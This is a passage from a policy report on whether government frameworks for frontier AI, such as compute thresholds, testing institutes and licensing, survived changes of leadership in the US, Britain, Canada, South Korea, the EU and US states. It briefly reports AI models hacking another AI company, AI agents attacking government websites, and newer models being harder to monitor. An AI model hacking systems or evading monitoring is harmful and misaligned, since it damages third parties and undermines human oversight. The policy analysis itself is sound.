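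Conner's claim that the administration was punishing companies for not complying is harder to establish. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a critical account of the testing centre's position, reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had taken concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent. Neither report mentions Anthropic refusing a test. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Anthropic was also in a separate legal fight with the Defense Department, which makes the motive even harder to identify. Conner acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have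 taken it.

Officials did not finish the voluntary framework until August, so the events of June and July show that the administration could delay a model without it. A licensing law would bar a developer from releasing a model until an official approved it, whereas OpenAI waited because the government asked it to. The next company could in principle refuse, though it might not dare to. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

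### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete by its deadline, but would not describe it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classifies the benchmarking and the threshold but not the framework. The official replied that the White House did not need to publicise everything it had left unclassified.

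Outsiders know about the framework from people briefed on the meetings that officials held with companies the next day. Those people told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of those terms. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. Officials from several agencies would take part in the 30-day review, during which the government would store the model in a high-security environment, restrict which employees could use it and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form instead of early versions.

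If that report is right, the framework differs from the order in two ways. It covers "national security risks", which could include much more than the cyber abilities the order refers to. It also exempts open models, which the order does not, even though a developer cannot recall an open model after releasing it. Advanced open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba fall outside the scheme. The standard for "state of the art" rises as the field advances, so a model could fail to qualify despite being better than one that qualified two years earlier.

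Companies had commented on a draft. But at the August meeting, officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text, so some participants were relying on memory, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) in September. The final text had no process for reporting incidents publicly, a notable omission because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune (2026) that the secrecy was "baffling" for rules on such an important technology. Firms that officials had not invited could not even judge whether to join, because they had not seen the scheme.

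Fortune (2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants Congress to replace the framework with a civilian-led system. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether the threshold has survived, since the next president could leave Order 14409 in place while the NSA raised the threshold so high that no model met it.

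### An accord, a task force and a new vocabulary

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now develops the Grok models, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four commitments for each company: internal controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee both.

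None of the four steps depends on a model crossing a threshold. Like the Seoul commitments of 2024, the accord leaves each company to judge its own models, although it adds an outside auditor. It suggests only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time." Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them.

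Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to hold the first board reviews by the January date too. A month earlier, the administration had not explained how it would monitor any of this.

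Also on 29 September, Trump signed an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. NIST changed the title of its AI web page by the next day. The order does not alter earlier regulations or presidential actions, so Order 14409 still refers to artificial intelligence. It also keeps the existing legal definition, so until Congress acts, the new term covers the same systems as the old one. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress, which put the deadline at 28 November.

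The testing centre was soon renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), sixteen months after Trump's Commerce Secretary had chosen its previous name.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, may matter more. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles, and none of them comes from the Commerce Department. They have 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says they will also examine how companies report breaches and other incidents. Their report could fill the gap Axios found in the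 framework or replace the framework.

### The testing centre loses its public role

The centre had looked secure in early May. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were still in force on renegotiated terms. With the three new agreements, it would test models from five leading American developers.

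In April the White House removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. In May officials made the centre take down its announcement of the new agreements. In June, the week after Trump signed Order 14409, Cairncross and others told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the order. The Hindustan Times reported that some officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in August after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has since served as acting director.

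Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still evaluating models and doing research as it had under Biden. Transformer judged that the centre had little influence over government decisions. It found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited Britain's AI Security Institute with discovering several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. This suggests that the American centre found less, but a centre under orders not to publish may have found vulnerabilities that nobody was free to credit.

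The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that, as of 8 November, the centre had no permanent director, published no research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. (Transformer put the British budget at nearly six times the centre's.) Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. This fits an October report by The Information, a technology news site, as cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The October report said that three senior staff would move to the White House under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and that Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier.

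Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings that the industry disliked. Others thought that staff who worked closer to the president might get more attention and money. Both could be true. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

CAISI's budget has been more stable than anything else about it. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the centre received $10 million in each of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 fiscal years. The first of those years ended while Biden was president, so the change of administration did not affect the figure. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte, a Republican, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million, and the committee's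 senior Democrat said she would have supported that amount. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says will have newly elected Democratic majorities.

### Did the 2023 framework survive after all?

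Trump's framework is similar enough to Biden's that a reader could take it for a revival. Both came from a presidential order, single out automated hacking, and aim to tell officials about dangerous models early.

| Part | 2023 framework | 2026 framework | Carried over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act | Executive Order 14409, with no statute invoked for its threshold | No |
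| Measuring body | AI Safety Institute in NIST; developers report their own tests | NSA director decides; the NIST centre still tests, with a smaller public role | In part |
| Threshold | Published compute figures, 10^26 or 10^23 FLOP | Classified level of cyber ability; reportedly closed models only | No |
| Consequence | Mandatory reports to the Commerce Department | Voluntary access for up to 30 days, with pressure from outside the order | No |
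| Name | Dual-use foundation model; AI Safety Institute | Covered frontier model; CAISSI | No |

If the earlier framework had survived, its parts should have kept working between January 2025 and June 2026, but only the centre did. For 498 days, no federal order set a threshold for advanced models, and no company had to report one. We would expect this gap if the administration instead built something new after a shock. We would also expect the new design to suit the shock, and a secret cyber benchmark run by the NSA suits a model that is unusually good at hacking.

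The centre, the surviving part of the old framework, kept its staff's expertise, its budget and its relationships with developers, so the government could test models in the spring of 2026 without starting from nothing. Supporters of the survival reading can point to this. But the new framework mostly bypassed the centre. Order 14409 gave the main decision to another agency, and the officials who restricted Mythos and delayed GPT-5.6 paid the centre little attention.

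Trump's officials may also have taken ideas from Biden's order without any institution passing them on. Biden's order had required developers to report tests on finding software flaws, and if Mythos took more than 10^26 operations to train, Anthropic would have had to report on it to the government. Trump's officials could have remembered this when they wrote their own order, but they did not say so. The statement of purpose in Trump's order praises him for removing his predecessor's constraints, and a government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes his policy as running "from clearing barriers in January 2025 to frontier security in 2026". Politicians seldom credit a rival, so the officials' silence about Biden's order is weak evidence about what they had read.

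The shock reading fits better, at least for the threshold and its consequence, which both count as new under this report's test of survival. It leaves open how large a shock has to be. Mythos is a single case, and it came when some officials already wanted more oversight and the government already had a laboratory that could test models.

The next president could revoke Order 14409 as easily as Order 14110 was revoked, and no company would lose a legal right, because under section 5 the order creates none. The Commerce Department would keep the export powers it used against Mythos, since they do not come from the order. A future administration could therefore abolish the threshold and still hold back a model it considered dangerous.

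## Changes of government in Britain, Canada and South Korea

Four new leaders took over AI frameworks in these countries between July 2024 and July 2026. Keir Starmer in Britain and Lee Jae-myung in South Korea replaced leaders from rival parties, while Mark Carney in Canada and Andy Burnham in Britain followed leaders of their own party. All four kept their country's public body that tests or studies advanced models. None of them inherited a compulsory threshold already in force, so none faced quite the same choice as Trump in January 2025.

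### Britain's institute under Sunak and Starmer

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had started that year with £100 million. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the jobs of testing advanced systems, doing safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. The first tests would cover abilities useful to criminals and weapon makers, harms to society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of developers' safeguards, and the risk that people lose control of a system.

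The institute had no legal power to do any of this. It was not a regulator, would not certify models as safe and had no say over their release. Companies had promised Sunak priority access to their models for the taskforce, and the government hoped they would give the institute the same access. So Britain had a body to measure AI capabilities but no threshold of its own, and a worrying result did not automatically trigger any action.

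Ministers also promised to keep funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until 2030, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. An election was due by January 2025, and the promise could not bind the winner.

Labour won in July 2024 and left the institute alone for seven months. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his department were handling. He added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

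The remit therefore covered fewer social harms and more crime. Kyle kept the risk that models might cause harm without anyone misusing them. The US commerce secretary left that risk out of his list of dangers when he renamed the American centre that June.

Party ideology explains these changes poorly. A party of the left would more likely have kept the work on bias, and a government that disliked its predecessor's remit could have changed it in July. Kyle said the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. The changes came 25 days after Trump's inauguration, which also fits a wish to stay on good terms with Washington, though the letter contains no evidence of that.

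Labour also kept funding the institute. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the June 2025 settlement included £240 million for it, or £80 million a year if spread evenly over three years. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* implies a lower figure of about $80 million a year, eight times the American centre's budget.

### Burnham breaks up the ministry

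In July 2026 Burnham succeeded Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister. Within days he abolished the technology ministry, which had included the institute as a directorate. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the institute and responsibility for AI strategy would move to the Cabinet Office. A new AI taskforce would serve the prime minister directly.

*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (James Ball, 2026) called AI policy the most fragmented part of the new arrangement. The culture ministry would oversee the government's AI incubator, and the business ministry would handle AI adoption and emerging technologies. One consultant who works closely with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. The change of leader within Labour therefore disrupted the government around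 the institute more than the change of party had two years earlier.

Burnham did not need Parliament's approval to move the institute, and he could have closed it just as easily. British governments often close and merge public bodies, a pattern that political scientists study. His early priorities were the cost of living, regional power and social care. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he later told MPs that he "had to be persuaded to appoint an AI minister in the Cabinet".

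By then Burnham was relieved that he had. In the autumn there were reports that AI agents had attacked government websites in several countries, and a cyberattack that Burnham said was "enabled using AI tools" forced Britain's benefits ministry to take services offline. The institute, though highly uncertain, wrote to warn him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November.

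He also asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He promised to seek an international agreement on AI safety, a "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The institute would draft standards for the talks.

His government had already put more money into the field. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £165 million for work on biological threats. The Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services, but Downing Street did not say how much of this the institute would get.

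The institute gained influence under a prime minister who had previously shown little interest in it, though probably more because of events than the change of leader. But a government without its own testers would have had nobody in-house to write that letter. In the same year, American officials told their centre to stop publishing its assessments.

### Labour's missing bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto had gone further, promising to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). A bill to do this would have needed a rule for deciding which models were the most powerful, probably a threshold.

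At first the Starmer government repeated the promise. In a reply to the Commons science committee, it agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would soon consult on proposals, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also planned to give the institute a basis in law, which would have made it harder to close or move.

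By July 2025 ministers had become vaguer. When an MP asked about statutory powers for the institute, the junior minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, did not mention it. She said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and she stressed the economic benefits of AI. By December the government had still not introduced a bill. LabourList's contributor, who supported one, blamed competing priorities.

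Neither a lack of votes nor Burnham's arrival explains the absence of a bill. Labour had a large majority in the Commons throughout, and the plan had stalled at least a year before Burnham took office.

He has not revived it so far. Evie Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at the party's 2026 conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the position. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit, but no law forbids the training itself. In any case, copyright law would do nothing about a dangerous model trained in California and sold in Britain.

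Later in October Narayan said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers. The government is passing a cyber security bill that requires essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill puts duties on the likely victims of an AI-assisted attack, but not on the companies that build the models.

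The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, on which Labour holds seven of the eleven seats, listed ten gaps in British safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The first is that the government has not defined which harms are acceptable or where the risk thresholds lie. At the 2024 Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted, ministers said they would work on that question.

The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the proposed new regulator would be separate from the institute and could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit a release. Ministers would decide how much risk to accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence. Keeping the two bodies apart has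 some merit, since companies might share less with testers who could also ban their products.

For now, the institute depends on the companies' goodwill. ITPro reported in October that the institute had "once again" gained access to major American models before release, which suggests its access had been interrupted. At the end of November, Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help.

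### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada came closer than Britain to binding rules. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, with fines for the worst offences of up to 5% of global revenue or C$25 million, whichever was greater. It left the definition of high-impact systems to later regulations. The government's later amendments classified these systems mainly by use, such as hiring or health care, and added duties for general-purpose models, but neither the original bill nor the amendments included a compute threshold.

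The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation ends a session and any government bill that has not passed, so the bill lapsed two months before Carney became prime minister in March. He soon called an election, after which his government would have needed a new bill to revive the plan.

Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI in May 2025. The next month, Solomon said that Canada had put too much weight on warnings and regulation, and that he would not reintroduce the earlier AI bill unchanged. By the end of 2025, the government had not introduced a replacement.

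The Canadian AI Safety Institute fared better. Trudeau's government launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Like the British institute, it sits within the executive, has no statute of its own and cannot compel companies to do anything. Under Carney it continued to fund research, and in July 2025 it joined the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for work on keeping AI systems under human control.

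Carney's Liberals dropped a Liberal bill, so party rivalry cannot be the reason. Even if Trudeau had stayed, he might well have failed to pass it, because it had spent two and a half years in Parliament and had critics in both industry and civil society.

### South Korea's threshold and where it is written

Of the three countries, only South Korea has a compute threshold, and its AI law passed during a constitutional crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, declared martial law on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly overturned the declaration within hours and impeached him on 14 December. On 26 December it passed the AI Basic Act with votes from both main parties. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, Lee Jae-myung won the election in June, and the act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026.

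The change of party matters less here than it first appears, because Lee's Democratic Party already held a majority in the Assembly that passed the act and had voted for it. Repealing the act would have meant admitting that the party had been wrong a few months earlier.

The act requires developers of systems trained with more than a certain amount of compute to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. A presidential decree, not the act, sets the amount at 10^26 FLOP and adds further conditions, including how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives and rights. When the act took effect, officials said no Korean model yet met these conditions.

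Lee's government wrote the decree and chose the same figure that Biden had used, a year after Trump revoked Biden's order. Lee or a successor can change the figure by amending the decree, without another Assembly vote, but only the Assembly can remove the duty attached to it.

The science ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would not impose fines and would investigate only in exceptional cases. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is trivial for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP. An order to correct or stop a violation could cost such a company far more.

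### The three countries side by side

| Part of the framework | Britain, 2024 and 2026 | Canada, 2025 | South Korea, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | No statute before or after | Bill lapsed before Carney took office | Act survived and took effect |
| Measuring body | Survived both changes | Survived | Survived |
| Threshold | None set by the government | None in the bill | 10^26 FLOP, set under Lee |
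| Consequence | Voluntary testing continues | Never began | Legal duty, with fines suspended until at least January 2027 |
| Name | Kept at both changes, replaced between them | Kept | Kept |

In this table, a change of party predicts little about what a new leader keeps, which suggests that partisanship is not the main danger to these frameworks. Starmer and Lee, who replaced leaders from rival parties, kept what they inherited, at least at first. Carney and Burnham, who succeeded leaders from their own parties, kept the institutes, but Carney dropped the planned law and Burnham has not introduced one.

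Legal form explains somewhat better which measures survived. The Korean statute survived a president's removal and an election, while the Canadian bill died because it was not yet law. But the British and Canadian institutes had no more legal protection than the bill, and both are still operating. Duties on companies may need a statute to survive a change of government, while institutes may not need one.

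The remaining explanation is the burden on companies. The British and Canadian institutes ask companies for some staff time and access to models, and companies can refuse. In return, the testers find flaws that a developer would want to repair. The bills in both countries would have imposed duties on companies that might not have wanted them, and neither became law. In the United States too, voluntary testing survived and compulsory reporting did not. South Korea is the exception because it kept compulsory duties. However, it postponed the penalties and chose a threshold above any Korean model, so its own developers have had little reason so far to fight the act.

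Four testing and research bodies, including the American centre and a Korean institute that opened in November 2024, have gone through five changes of leader, and all kept working each time. This is enough for a rough estimate of the survival rate. On the same starting assumption as in the American case, the probability that the true rate is below p, after five survivals out of five, is p^6. Setting this equal to 0.025 and 0.975 gives a 95% range of about 54% to nearly 100%.

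However, those five survivals are not independent. Governments founded all four bodies within about thirteen months and in the same international network, while AI was becoming steadily more capable and more worrying. If the five survivals count as only one observation because of this shared history, the range widens to between 16% and 99%. Burnham had also been in office for less than five months when he addressed MPs in November 2026, so he had had little time to lose interest.

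None of these countries has yet changed government with a compulsory threshold in operation. Britain and Canada never had one, and President Lee's government set the South Korean figure. His single five-year term ends in June 2030. If the threshold is still in force then, his successor will be the first South Korean president to inherit one.

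## Thresholds written into law in the European Union and American states

Trump could end Biden's compute threshold with one signature because it rested on an executive order. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have put their rules for advanced models into legislation, which takes many more people to undo. So far, legislation has protected thresholds better than the executive order did. In July 2026 the EU postponed large parts of its AI law but did not change the compute threshold, and California's threshold is still in force after a year of pressure from the White House. But none of these governments has yet come under a new leader who opposed its law. The governors of California and New York also insisted on weaker duties before signing.

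### Systemic risk at 10^25

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for model developers on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials can establish this with benchmarks and other technical tools, or rely on the presumption in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

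A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model reaches the threshold or after learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. This argument must be based on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

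The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, how autonomously the model can act, which tools it can use and how many people use it. If at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, the Commission presumes that it has a high impact on the market. Officials who thought 10^25 was too high or too low could therefore make exceptions for individual models without changing the law.

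Developers of models in this class must test them, including by simulating attacks, and must reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering.

The Commission can change the figure by delegated act, but the European Parliament or the member governments in the Council can block the change within three months, or take the power away. Article 51 says the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which Pinsent Masons calls a statutory duty. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says only that it "may" update them. The difference matters little in practice, because the Commission decides when an update is necessary. A new Commission that wanted to free most developers from the duties could propose 10^27, and the change would take effect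 unless a majority in the Parliament or the Council blocked it.

Ursula von der Leyen has led the Commission since 2019, and her second term runs until 2029. The EU therefore shows how a threshold fares when political priorities shift under the same leader, but not yet how one fares under a successor.

### What the Omnibus delayed

Those priorities shifted a good deal. In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act as part of a wider campaign to cut the burden of EU rules on business. The proposal became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026.

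The Omnibus mainly postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines by their use rather than their compute. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The reason given in the Omnibus's preamble is that late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

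The Omnibus left the threshold unchanged. The AI Act Service Desk marks every passage that the Omnibus amended and marks none in Article 51. The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for overseeing an AI system when the same company built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). Lawmakers added a ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

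The large concessions in the amendments all concerned duties that had not yet begun. The amendments did weaken one duty that had applied since February 2025. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is therefore nearly right in stating that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force.

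The model rules escaped partly because they had applied since August 2025 and the biggest developers had already arranged to comply with them. The number and nationality of the companies affected probably mattered too. The high-risk rules affect thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, and the preamble emphasizes the burden on smaller firms. Few European companies train models above 10^25 FLOP, a level of training that the Commission estimated in 2024 would cost tens of millions of euros. The threshold mostly restricts American companies, which have less support in the European Parliament. This second explanation is an inference from who benefited, and would be weaker if European developers had asked for relief and failed to get it.

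### The Commission's first questions

For the first year of the model rules, the Commission had no power to enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The evaluation unit started with 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The American testing centre had about as many when Biden left office, but it never had the European unit's legal powers.

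The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that each was less simple than its title, "Simple request for information", suggests. By November the Commission had put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions and an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

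Uuk's newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, but the requests are not in dispute. They show that the duty operates, though not what the Commission would do if a company gave a poor answer. A future Commission could also end enforcement quietly, simply by no longer sending requests.

### California's veto and its second attempt

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first threshold bill on 29 September 2024 and signed its replacement exactly a year later. Both bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations, but their requirements for developers were very different.

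The first bill, SB 1047, covered models that exceeded that figure and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down completely and a yearly independent audit. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not account for where people would use a model.

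The replacement, SB 53, is open to the same objection because it also selects models by compute, but it drops the shutdown requirement, the audits and the ban on release. Newsom and the companies that had lobbied him probably cared less about the threshold than about the requirements for models above it, though Newsom may instead have changed his mind about compute in the meantime.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one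 that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also protects employees who report dangers.

Only the state's attorney general can sue a company for breaking these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

### New York, Illinois and the November elections

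New York's RAISE Act had a similar history, but over six months. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law follows SB 53 closely, drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of those amounts. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a stricter deadline than California's. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers.

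| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | Publish a framework and follow it, report incidents | Much as in California, with faster incident reports |
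| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can change the figure | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Legislature and governor | Legislature and governor |

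Illinois joined them in 2026 with its own law for advanced models, SB 315. All three states elected governors and attorneys general on 3 November, and only one of the six offices changed hands. Xavier Becerra, a Democrat and Biden's former health secretary, will succeed Newsom, who could not run again, according to KPBS's *Democrat Xavier Becerra wins California governor’s race, defeating Republican Steve Hilton* (2026). Rob Bonta remains California's attorney general, according to Eslinger's *Calif. AG Rob Bonta Wins 2nd Term Over Michael Gates* (2026).

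New York voters re-elected Governor Kathy Hochul (WXXI News, *Kathy Hochul re-elected New York governor, defeats Bruce Blakeman*, 2026) and Attorney General Letitia James (WAMC, *New York Attorney General James wins reelection to third term*, 2026). In Illinois, Democrats won every statewide office and enlarged their legislative majorities (CBS News, *Illinois Democrats sweep statewide races, expand already-historic supermajorities in House and Senate*, 2026), so Governor JB Pritzker and Attorney General Kwame Raoul remain in office.

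When Becerra takes office in January 2027, he will be the first American leader to inherit a compulsory, statutory compute threshold. His succession will be an easy test of whether such a threshold survives a change of administration. He belongs to Newsom's party, and he campaigned on defending California against Trump, which gives him a reason to keep a law that Trump's officials would like to override. He will appoint the head of the emergency office that receives the incident reports, so he could let the office neglect that work. But he cannot order Bonta to stop enforcing the law, because Californians elect their attorney general separately.

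### Federal attempts to override the states

The greater danger to the state laws is federal pre-emption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, so Congress could remove all three state thresholds at once without any state repealing its law.

In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That vote makes opposition look stronger than it was, because Republican senators had been negotiating over a shorter moratorium until the night before. When the deal collapsed, even the moratorium's main sponsor, Ted Cruz of Texas, voted to remove it.

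Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a conflicting state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the dispute up to the end of November, when it was still unclear whether a court would rule before Congress legislated.

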